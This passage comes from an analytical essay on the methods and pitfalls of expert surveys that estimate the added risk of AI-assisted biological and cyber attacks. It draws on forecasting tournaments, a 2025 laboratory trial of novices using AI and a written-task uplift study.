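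Adamczewski pools both descriptions and both formats into one distribution, and recommends reporting it that way. He has a good reason, since he found that the press and other commentators quote the earlier task date far more often than the occupation date. But the pooled answers vary widely. For automation by 2048, the middle half runs from 1% to 60%. Some of this range comes from disagreement between researchers, and some from the fact that they were answering different questions. Anyone who saw only the pooled figures would take all of it for disagreement.

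### Percentages and very small chances

A respondent to the AI Impacts survey who thinks a chance is one in a million has to convert it to 0.0001% and then type a figure that looks like a mistake. Typing 0% or 1% is easier.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods discusses the concern that people who aren't used to probabilities say "5%" when they mean something like 0.01%, or even 0.000001%. Respondents did tend to choose convenient numbers. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad, the 45th percentile and the median were both 5%, so a sizeable group chose exactly that figure. In another part of the survey, respondents estimated how much AI progress would have been lost if there had been half as much funding, computing power and so on. Grace and colleagues received far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected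 that people had misunderstood the question. The median chance of automating every occupation within ten years was zero, by which some respondents may have meant "impossible" and others "very unlikely".

Rounding up tiny probabilities could matter more for weapons estimates than the choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities. Suppose two experts both think an attack has a one in 100,000 chance of happening this year. One types 0.001%, while the other feels the chance is tiny but real and types 1%. Their answers differ by a factor of a thousand, even though their beliefs are the same. No change of format from years to probabilities has produced a gap close to that size, and a few people who round this way would be enough to extend the upper tail of a panel's estimates.

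AI Impacts varied the wording of its extinction question. It gave each respondent one of three versions at random, one of which was limited to the next hundred years, and also asked everyone about extremely bad outcomes. In 2023 the medians were 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the other. These particular changes made little difference, whereas wording changes in this field often make a lot. However, all four questions asked for a probability, and people who turn tiny chances into 5% would presumably do so in all of them, so the similar medians can't show whether respondents overstated small chances.

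Answers also cluster at round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one round number to another. Portfolio reports that the median for the general version of the extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the fourth survey, which may only reflect a modest number of respondents moving from one round number to the next.

A designer can make small chances easier to express by asking for "1 in X", or by listing rare events for comparison, such as the roughly one in a million chance that lightning will strike a given American this year. An expert can then judge whether a biological attack is more or less likely than that. But the list also suggests that one in a million is a normal answer, just as a box for percentages suggests that 1% or 5% is. If experts gave lower answers with the new format than with percentages, that would show that the format matters, but not which set of answers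 was closer to what they believed.

Biosecurity experts are probably less prone than AI researchers who seldom think about rare events to give a round figure when they just mean "unlikely". The median baseline in the 2025 biorisk survey was 0.3%, so some of those experts were willing to enter a fraction of a percent. Others entered a round 1% or 5%, which could be an estimate or just a way of saying "unlikely".

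### The four-part interval question

A single number also doesn't show how sure the expert is. Designers can ask for an interval, but experts tend to make their intervals too narrow. Researchers detect this overconfidence by collecting many intervals meant to contain the truth nine times in ten and counting how often they do.

The four-part question, which Murray and colleagues used for cyber risks, is meant to reduce it. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally a level of confidence in the interval. The limits come first because an expert who began with a best guess would tend to stay close to it when choosing them. Experts state their own confidence level because someone told to produce a 90% interval may write down whatever range feels natural, and the researchers then treat it as a 90% interval. If asked for a confidence level, the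 same person might admit to being only 60% sure.

Intervals given at different confidence levels aren't comparable, so the researchers have to stretch or shrink them to a common level, and for small probabilities the method matters. Suppose an expert is 60% confident that a probability lies between 0.1% and 5%, with a best guess of 1%. The simplest way to reach 90% confidence is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 1.5. This raises the upper limit to 7% but lowers the lower limit to an impossible minus 0.35%. Raising the ratio between the best guess and each limit to the power of 1.5 avoids negative values. The lower limit goes from ten times smaller than the best guess to about 32 times smaller, or 0.03%, and the upper limit goes from five times larger to about 11 times larger, or 11%. The top of the expert's range can therefore be 7% or 11%, depending on which method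 the researchers choose without the expert seeing it.

The true risk of an AI-assisted epidemic is unknown, so researchers can't check how often experts' intervals contain it. Evidence that the format reduces overconfidence therefore has to come from subjects where the answers are known. Better intervals would also do little to reduce disagreement within a panel, because the experts' best guesses would be as far apart as before.

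### Figures seen beforehand

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate. It is hard to distinguish from learning. If researchers tell an expert that the yearly baseline is 0.5% and the expert's estimate moves towards it, the expert may just have learned from it. The shift is a problem when the expert gives the number more weight than it deserves. A supplied baseline for biological attacks may not deserve much weight, because there are hardly any records of such attacks.

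A supplied baseline can also remove disagreement from the results without resolving it. Suppose two experts both think AI would triple the risk of an attack, but one puts the baseline at 0.1% and the other at 1%. Without a supplied baseline, they would answer 0.3% and 3%. If the researchers supply a baseline of 0.5% and both experts use it, they both answer 1.5%. The tenfold gap disappears, though neither has changed their mind about AI and they may still disagree about the baseline. If the researchers had supplied 0.05% instead, the experts would have agreed just as closely on 0.15%, a tenth of the risk.

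Giving experts a baseline can be reasonable when the aim is to learn what they think about uplift, because it takes the baseline out of dispute. Researchers studying ransomware did this with their panel. But it is misleading to quote the resulting 1.5% as the experts' estimate of the risk, because they contributed only the ratio of three, which was applied to a baseline they were given.

Murray and colleagues came closest to testing anchoring on a security specialist when they showed their reviewer false baselines. The reviewer objected to all of them, but this provides little evidence about anchoring, because a person can object to a number and still give an estimate closer to it than they otherwise would have. To measure the pull, the researchers would have needed estimates from similar people who saw different baselines or none.

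Whole documents can act as anchors too. Righetti calls one of his survey results validation rather than independent evidence because of what the respondents had been shown. The same caution applies to the eleven people who reviewed his model, since they had his draft report. Their medians were about two-thirds of his own estimates, both with and without further AI progress. People in this field differ by factors of a hundred, so agreement this close would be impressive if the reviewers had made their estimates independently. As it is, their medians could be close to his either because they found his arguments good or because they stayed near the numbers they had seen.

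The direction of any pull is easier to work out than its size. Seeing a figure first draws estimates towards it, and the reviewers' medians were below Righetti's figures. If his figures influenced the reviewers at all, the reviewers would probably have estimated a still lower risk without seeing them.

Even the AI Impacts survey may have an anchor of this kind, because its invitation links to the results of earlier rounds. AI Impacts discusses the links because they might affect who takes part, and argues that the linked documents don't give prominence to extinction. But those documents contain the dates that earlier respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence, so anyone who followed the links would start the survey knowing roughly what other researchers had said. That could make the answers within each format more alike. It can't explain the gap between the two formats, because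 AI Impacts assigned respondents to a format at random afterwards.

### A rising series of conditions

Surveys of AI risk often present conditions in steps. The designers might ask for the yearly risk of an epidemic if 5%, then 25%, then 50% of novices succeed at some laboratory work with an AI system's help. An expert who answers 0.5% to the first question has to give at least 0.5% to the second, because more capable novices can hardly make an attack less likely. An expert who repeats 0.5% may also feel that they have missed the point of being asked again.

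An expert's first answer shapes the later ones, even though the expert has the least to base it on. If the baseline is 0.3% and the risk added by AI is proportional to the share of novices who succeed, an expert who first answers 0.5% has added 0.2 points and should then answer 1.3% and 2.3%. An expert who first answers 2% has added 1.7 points and should then answer 8.8% and 17.3%. Both sets of estimates rise at every step and follow the same rule, but the final estimates differ more than sevenfold because of the first guess.

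A chart of the panel's medians would climb steadily from left to right. That is weak evidence about AI, because a respondent who knew nothing about biology but wanted to be consistent would produce the same shape. The upward trend supports the order of the conditions, which few people would have disputed, much better than it supports the level of risk at any of them. This is a logical argument and doesn't rest on an experiment with weapons experts. The size of the steps may contain some information, provided the experts considered how much more capable the novices had become and didn't just add a bit each time.

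In the AI Impacts surveys, the two versions of the question also give the same direction but different levels, in this case across survey rounds rather than conditions. From 2022 to 2023 to the fourth round, the task date moved from 2060 to 2047 to 2042, and the occupation date from 2164 to 2116 to 2098. Researchers' expectations moved earlier each time under both versions, but the two dates were more than 50 years apart in all three rounds.

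To be consistent, experts in the 2025 biorisk survey had to give at least as high an estimate for the case where 50% of non-experts make influenza virus as for the case where 10% do. The written virology test was not part of that series, so its median estimate could be higher than the median for the 50% case. If the designers had presented the test as a first step towards success in the laboratory, many of the same experts would probably have given the 50% case the higher estimate.

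## Does it matter who is asked?

Survey designers can't draw a random sample of experts on AI uplift, because no list of them exists like the electoral roll that pollsters can use for voters. Estimating uplift takes knowledge of how laboratory work or network intrusion goes in practice, who would attempt an attack, and how fast AI systems are improving. Few people know all of this. A virologist may have no view on AI progress, and an intelligence analyst who has studied terrorists for decades may never have grown a cell culture. Survey designers therefore recruit people who know part of the answer and have to guess the rest.

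In the 2025 biorisk survey, 78% of the experts had a doctorate, and the most common fields of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%). The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't report how many had expertise in AI, although the scenarios depended on what AI could do. The panel expected AI to take years longer to match top virologists than it actually did.

### How people get onto a panel

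Workshops on AI and biosecurity are a convenient place to find people who have thought about both subjects, but attendees are probably more worried than their profession as a whole, because a biologist who considers the danger far-fetched has little reason to go. The same is probably true of people at biosecurity think tanks, and even more so of people at organisations that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Survey designers who recruit through personal networks tend to get people who share their assumptions, which can make a panel's answers too high or too low, and also too similar to each other.

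Recruiting from university biology departments selects less for concern about weapons, but the resulting bias is harder to guess. Professors may underrate how hard a technique is for a novice because they find it routine, or overrate it because they remember years of failed experiments. All these directions of bias are plausible guesses, and measuring them would require asking the same weapons question to panels recruited in different ways.

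Recruitment can have a large effect on the results when a field is divided. Suppose one camp puts the yearly risk of some attack at 1% and the other puts it at 0.01%. The median is 1% if 60% of the panel comes from the first camp, but 0.01% if only 40% does. Replacing one member in five therefore changes the median a hundredfold, even though no expert has changed their estimate. The interquartile range is 0.01% to 1% in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the shift. If 80% of the panel comes from one camp, both quartiles fall within that camp, and the median and interquartile range no longer show any disagreement. Real panels include people between the two extremes, so their medians usually move less abruptly. But on a panel of nine, like the one that estimated ransomware risks, replacing a single member could still change the median substantially.

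The people invited then decide whether to take part. About 3% of those invited to the 2025 biorisk survey completed it, after being warned that it could take 15 hours. Someone who thinks AI-assisted bioterrorism is a fantasy would probably decline so long a survey. Specialists with access to secret information may also have declined, and it's unclear whether their estimates would have been higher or lower.

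Published entry rules help readers judge a panel. All 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had at least two years of professional work on AI risk or at least three substantive works on the subject, and 228 had both. Of those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. But clear rules don't make a panel neutral. All but three of the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and few people would do that if they thought the risk was trivial.

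### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups the same biological questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats. The questions covered biological risk in general, so the answers are not estimates of AI uplift.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group and revised them. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate, after which everyone could revise their forecasts again, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants also had incentives to persuade one another.

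Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk. According to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, eight of the 14 were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors and one was a professor, with some holding more than one role. Six worked on health security, and only one each on synthetic biology and bioengineering.

These are the two groups' median estimates. The first six rows give the chance of an event by 2100, and the last three give the expected number of events by 2050.

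| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen causes human extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 3.63% | 8.14% |
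| Biological weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 2 | 3.4 |
| Biological weapon kills more than 100,000 people | 0.19 | 0 |
| Laboratory escape kills more than 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |

(Extinction here means a population below 5,000. The deaths of 1% or 10% of humanity have to occur within five years. The figures for weapons add together the medians for states and for other attackers.)

For engineered pathogens, the gap between experts and superforecasters grows with the severity of the event. The experts' estimate is about 2.6 times the superforecasters' for the deaths of 1% of humanity, nearly four times for 10%, and a hundred times for extinction. Surveys of AI uplift usually ask about smaller, nearer-term events, and the two groups' results were close in the 2025 survey. The choice between experts and superforecasters may therefore matter much less in these surveys than in questions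 about extinction.

The experts weren't consistently more worried than the superforecasters. They expected more attacks with over 1,000 deaths, but fewer laboratory escapes on that scale. Their median forecast for weapons attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero. Yet their median estimate was a one in ten chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or some 80 million people, by 2100.

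Williams offers two explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes. Or the experts may have been thinking of a cause the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. The dates also differ, and most of the biological questions were optional, so the medians may come from different people.

### Months of debate

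*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" overall in the tournament, after months of debate and millions of words. The superforecasters and experts moved further apart on the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. By the end, the superforecasters had cut their estimate roughly tenfold, while the experts had raised theirs slightly. Both groups cut their estimates of extinction from a natural pathogen about tenfold. Their estimates for the deaths of 10% of humanity stayed within the same order of magnitude.

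However, participants never formally debated the questions about extinction and the 10% threshold. The institute feared that written arguments about how a pathogen could kill so many people might give an attacker ideas, so it asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without requesting reasons. The hundredfold gap is therefore weak evidence about whether argument can bring the two groups together. Participants did debate the questions about 1% of humanity, and the groups' final estimates still differed by more than a factor of two.

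The number of biorisk experts also fell from 14 in the first survey to seven in the last. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so the experts' 1% median for extinction is one person's answer. The number of superforecasters fell from 89 to 73, so their median depends much less on any one person. Williams found the same changes among people who completed both surveys, so the dropouts don't explain them, but replacing one of the seven experts could still have changed the final median.

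Recruitment probably pushed the experts' estimates up. The institute advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, where existential risk is a common topic, and contacted university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on such risks. About 42% of all the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. When a reader asked about the biorisk experts' backgrounds, the institute replied that it expected them to be more concerned about catastrophe than people at a global health security conference. It then edited the post to say that even the full group was unlikely to be representative of the field. It added that it didn't know what a proper list of biorisk experts to sample from would look like.

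Despite this, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* takes the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes, partly because they reflect the judgment of many people. The tournament had many superforecasters but few biorisk experts.

### Familiarity and concern

People who know the arguments for a risk tend to be more worried about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured this among people who work in AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Most of the AI safety researchers who answered came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

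Respondents rated how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The better they knew it, the less they agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. (The survey's abstract has a misleading figure here. It says that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

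Occupation made a bigger difference. Asked to rate the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. A panel of academics alone would slightly agree with the statement, while a panel with equal numbers of academics and safety researchers would average about 2.4 and clearly disagree. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, so their average is rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the 1.7-point gap between them and academics.

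Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but it could equally be that people who are already worried choose to read about AI safety. Field also gave respondents a short, randomly chosen text and then asked for their opinions again. Some texts warned about advanced technology, while one was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted too little to establish any effect. This result doesn't support the idea that learning the arguments causes concern, though the test was weak because the reading took less than five minutes.

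The survey is about AI in general, including the fear that people will lose control of it, so its numbers don't apply to biological or cyber attacks. Designers of surveys on those attacks still face a similar problem, because many of the people who know most about the misuse of AI chose to study it out of concern. Relying on them probably raises the estimate, but excluding them would remove much of the panel's knowledge.

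### The LEAP panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "carefully chosen panel of 339 experts" who make forecasts every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists selection bias among the limits of expert surveys and suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes in opinion from noise. Repeated surveys don't correct a bias in who joined the panel, however, so that bias remains in every round of results.

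In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 4% a year for the experts and 1.7% for the public, so the experts' figure is only a little more than twice the public's. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts, the reverse of the 2022 tournament, so neither group is always the more worried one.

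The Forecasting Research Institute's wording of this question covered more than attacks. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Another question in the survey covered only crime, asking about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly \$21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert forecast \$46 billion if AI progresses slowly and \$70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so we can't tell from it whether another panel would have answered differently.

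### Weighting experts by their record

Designers can also test the members of a panel and give more weight to those who do well. Recruiting superforecasters is a crude version of this that gives full weight to people with a good enough record and none to anyone else. The best-known version with graded weights is the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model".

In Cooke's model, experts first answer test questions, or "seed" questions, whose answers the researchers know and the experts don't. For each one, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values below the lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle one, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern at least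 as much by chance. The informativeness score *I* is higher for experts with narrower intervals, because anyone can be safe by giving enormous ranges. The weight is

$$w = C \times I$$

and researchers can set it to zero for anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. Expert A gives wide intervals, and Expert B gives narrower ones that are twice as informative. For each expert, half of the true values that fall inside the intervals are above the middle estimate and half are below it.

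| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values below, inside and above the range | 1, 8, 1 | 2, 6, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Share of the total weight | 80% | 20% |

Expert B's narrow intervals don't make up for missing the true value four times in ten. If A then puts the yearly risk of an attack at 0.1% and B puts it at 2%, the simple average is 1.05% and the weighted average is about 0.47%. The weighting more than halves the estimate, much as if the designer had invited several more people who agreed with A. The full model combines the experts' whole distributions rather than single figures.

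With so few questions, the weights also depend heavily on luck. If one of the true values in the upper half of A's range had fallen below the range instead, A's calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31 and the combined estimate would have risen to about 0.85%. More test questions would make the weights steadier, but suitable ones are scarce because they should resemble the real question, and there is no stock of past AI-assisted biological attacks to ask about. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as benchmark scores or laboratory results, and hope that skill at predicting these carries over to estimating the risk of an attack.

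The 2022 tournament gives some reason to doubt that it matters who is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored participants on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers had become known. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and accuracy on these questions barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risks. Giving more weight to the more accurate participants would therefore have favoured neither the high estimates of those risks nor the low ones, except by chance.

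Scores on questions about rare events can mislead. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple forecast of no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who thinks biological attacks are practically impossible would score well on such questions in most years, even if the real risk were 1% a year.

The choice of test questions can therefore decide whose estimates count. On four questions about AI benchmarks and mathematics contests, the tournament's experts had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. A test using those questions would give the experts more weight, while one based on a later laboratory trial would favor the superforecasters, whose predictions were closest to the result. More data is available for testing security panels, because the FBI publishes new figures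 for cybercrime losses every year. But someone could forecast the total well from the trend in ordinary fraud and still have little idea how much an AI system helps a criminal break into a network.

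## How did forecasts compare with a real laboratory trial?

Researchers can't check forecasts of AI-assisted attacks, but they can measure how much AI helps novices in a laboratory and compare the result with experts' predictions. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result before it came out.

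### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups spent four hours a day in an equipped laboratory, where they had safety training but no teaching. They attempted five tasks with low-risk materials. The three "core" tasks, which model building a virus from its genetic sequence, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

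The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) achieved it. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet-only group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is little evidence that AI made people perform worse, since one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal.

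Results on the individual tasks were more favorable to AI. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells (69% against 55%). After the trial, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that pools all five tasks. It estimates the ratio for completing the core tasks at 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial therefore suggests that AI gives a small benefit and that a very large one is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out no benefit.

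Part of the remaining uncertainty comes from the researchers' own bad forecast. To decide how many people to recruit, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

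### What the panel predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each forecaster predicted what percentage of each group of novices would complete the three core tasks. The table's ratios and differences are calculated from the median forecasts, so they may not match those of a typical forecaster.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
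|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 21.6 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups of forecasters gave medians that were too high, but their forecasts were much closer for the internet-only group than for the AI group. The internet-only group had only 76 people, so its result of 6.6% is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%, which includes the panel's 12%. The AI group's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, which is less than half of the panel's 27% and below even the superforecasters' 16%.

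The virologists did worst at predicting success rates. Their median forecast for novices without AI was more than four times the actual rate, which fits the suspicion that specialists underrate the difficulty of work they find routine. But their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, almost exactly what the pooled model later estimated, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The superforecasters were therefore the better guide to how many novices could do the work, and the virologists may have been the better guide to AI's relative effect, though this could easily be luck.

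Even the ranking by success rates is uncertain. The institute ran t-tests, which calculate the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one by chance if the groups didn't really differ. Researchers usually want this probability, called the p-value, to be below 0.05.

| Comparison | Condition | Medians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else | Internet only | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
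| Virologists and everyone else | With AI | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | Internet only | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | With AI | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |

None of the four comparisons is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, even though the experts' median in the third is more than twice the superforecasters'. A t-test compares averages, and a few superforecasters with very high answers would bring the averages closer together without moving the median much.

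The institute also drew thousands of imitation panels from the real respondents, a method called bootstrapping, and found the same order of groups in more than 75% of them. It calls the order robust, which seems generous because the order may have differed in up to a quarter of the panels. The trial is decent evidence that most people expected too much of AI, but weaker evidence about which kind of expert to ask.

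The participants' opinions suggest one reason forecasters overestimated AI's help. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Probably few of the 77 forecasters had watched a novice use AI in a laboratory for weeks, so most, like the internet-only group, were presumably judging its help without having seen it used there.

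### Skill and risk

Specialists have argued for years about how far a novice can get in a laboratory without hands-on training. If this disagreement caused the wide range of risk estimates, people who agreed about novices should also roughly agree about risk.

The institute could test this because it had also asked the panel for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do \$1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, the same as in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel for a similar event. The lower quartile was 0.005% and the upper quartile 1%, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

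The institute then selected the 15 people who had most accurately answered twelve questions about the trial's results. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Their median risk estimate was 0.18%, with quartiles at 0.01% and 0.725%. They had been about equally accurate in predicting what novices could do, but the upper quartile of their risk estimates was more than 70 times the lower quartile.

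Quartiles from 15 people are rough, and the cutoff was arbitrary, as the institute acknowledges. But the panel's answers to another set of questions suggest the same thing. The institute asked respondents to imagine that the trial was repeated in 2026 with newer models, and to estimate the outbreak risk given various results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3% if 50% did, so a tenfold increase in novices' success raised the median estimate only about fourfold.

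Suppose everyone shared that view of how risk depends on skill, and the same relationship held at all levels. For two people's risk estimates to differ 200-fold, their estimates of novices' success rate would have to differ by a factor of about 4,000. For example, one might expect 0.02% of novices to succeed and the other 80%. Hardly anyone who has thought about the question can hold such extreme views, so most of the disagreement about risk must have other causes.

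The other steps between skill and risk, such as how many people would attempt an attack, are one likely source. Accidents are another, because novices' skill hardly affects the risk from professional laboratories.

Better evidence on novices' skill would therefore probably leave most of the spread in risk estimates in place. The trial was still worth running because it measured novices' baseline ability. Its co-author Righetti says in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that this had been a major point of disagreement.

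### Three months later

Three months after the first survey, the institute surveyed the respondents again, having told them the trial's results and shown them one another's predictions. Sixty-five of the original 77 answered. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If each of the 35 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

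The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is less informative than the count of individual changes, because the median also depends on whom the institute includes. A footnote explains that one of its charts shows a first-round median of 0.2% because it covers all 77 people and not just the 65 who returned. By that account, leaving out twelve respondents moved the median as much as the new information did. (The main text gives 0.3% for all 77, so rounding may be part of the explanation.)

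The interquartile ranges of respondents' risk estimates for the imagined future trials were also substantially narrower than in the first survey. The institute suggests that the trial's result and the other forecasts had brought the estimates closer together.

This may well be right, but the survey can't show whether the trial result or the other forecasts caused the change, because all 65 respondents received both. Someone who moved from 2% to 0.5% might have concluded that AI is less useful in a laboratory than they thought, or might have noticed that most of the panel was below 1% and felt out of line. Only the first reason reflects new knowledge about biology. There was also no group that received neither, so three months of other news and simply answering again could have contributed.

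Six of the 15 most accurate forecasters lowered their estimates, as did 20 of the other 50 respondents, which is 40% of each group. If surprise at the result was the main reason for lowering an estimate, the accurate forecasters should have done so less often, because they had the least reason to be surprised. Their median also fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, at least as large a proportional drop as the whole panel's. Seeing the other forecasts may therefore have mattered, though an accurate forecaster can also learn from having a guess confirmed, and 15 people are too few to settle the question.

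The interquartile range can narrow without any convergence. If the quartiles are 0.1% and 1% and everyone cuts their estimate by a third, the quartiles become 0.067% and 0.67%. The distance between them shrinks from 0.9 to 0.6 percentage points, but the upper quartile is still ten times the lower. Since most of the changes were downward, this could explain some of the narrowing. Comparing the ratios between the quartiles in the two rounds would show how much.

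The respondents made very similar forecasts of novices' skill. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, with quartiles at 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, five successes would be 6.5% and six would be 7.8%, so the middle half of the respondents predicted nearly the same outcome. For 2030, the median was 11%, with quartiles at 8% and 15%. All these figures are close to the 2025 result, which the respondents had just seen. That result was a sensible starting point, but it came from nine successes in total, too few to support the certainty that such similar forecasts suggest.

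### The same generation of AI on written tasks

Zhang's study of written and computer-based tasks found a much larger uplift. It gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who could program, did the computing tasks, usually one each. The AI models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which participants in the laboratory trial could also use.

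Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' chance of a right answer divided by their chance of a wrong one. The novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets where experts' scores were available, though the experts had worked without AI and had less time.

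These results and those from the laboratory show how much the estimated uplift depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Producing a harmless virus (laboratory) | 12% | 18% | 1.5 |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 55% | 69% | 1.2 |
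| Assembling DNA (laboratory) | 18% | 16% | 0.9 |
| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The models were roughly the same, so differences between them can't explain why AI multiplied scores by five on a virology test but had no measurable effect on the core laboratory tasks. The participants differed somewhat, and some of Zhang's had experience in testing language models. But the most obvious explanation is that a written question requires text, which a language model can produce, while a laboratory task also requires a person to recognise bad advice and carry out good advice by hand.

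Some of the difference also comes from the different starting rates. Since 55% of the internet-only group could grow cells, even perfect help could have raised that rate by a factor of only 1.8. Their score on the virology test was 5.1%, which could have risen by a factor of nearly 20. The gap between the ratios of 1.2 for growing cells and 5.4 for the virology test may therefore overstate the difference in how useful the AI was.

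Zhang found that AI improved scores on every set of problems except one. In that set, both groups received the scientific paper that the task was based on, so the internet-only group didn't have to find it. The internet-only group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable than the others. Still, it is plausible that AI helps with such tasks in large part by finding the right source, and that the uplift largely disappears if the comparison group already has it.

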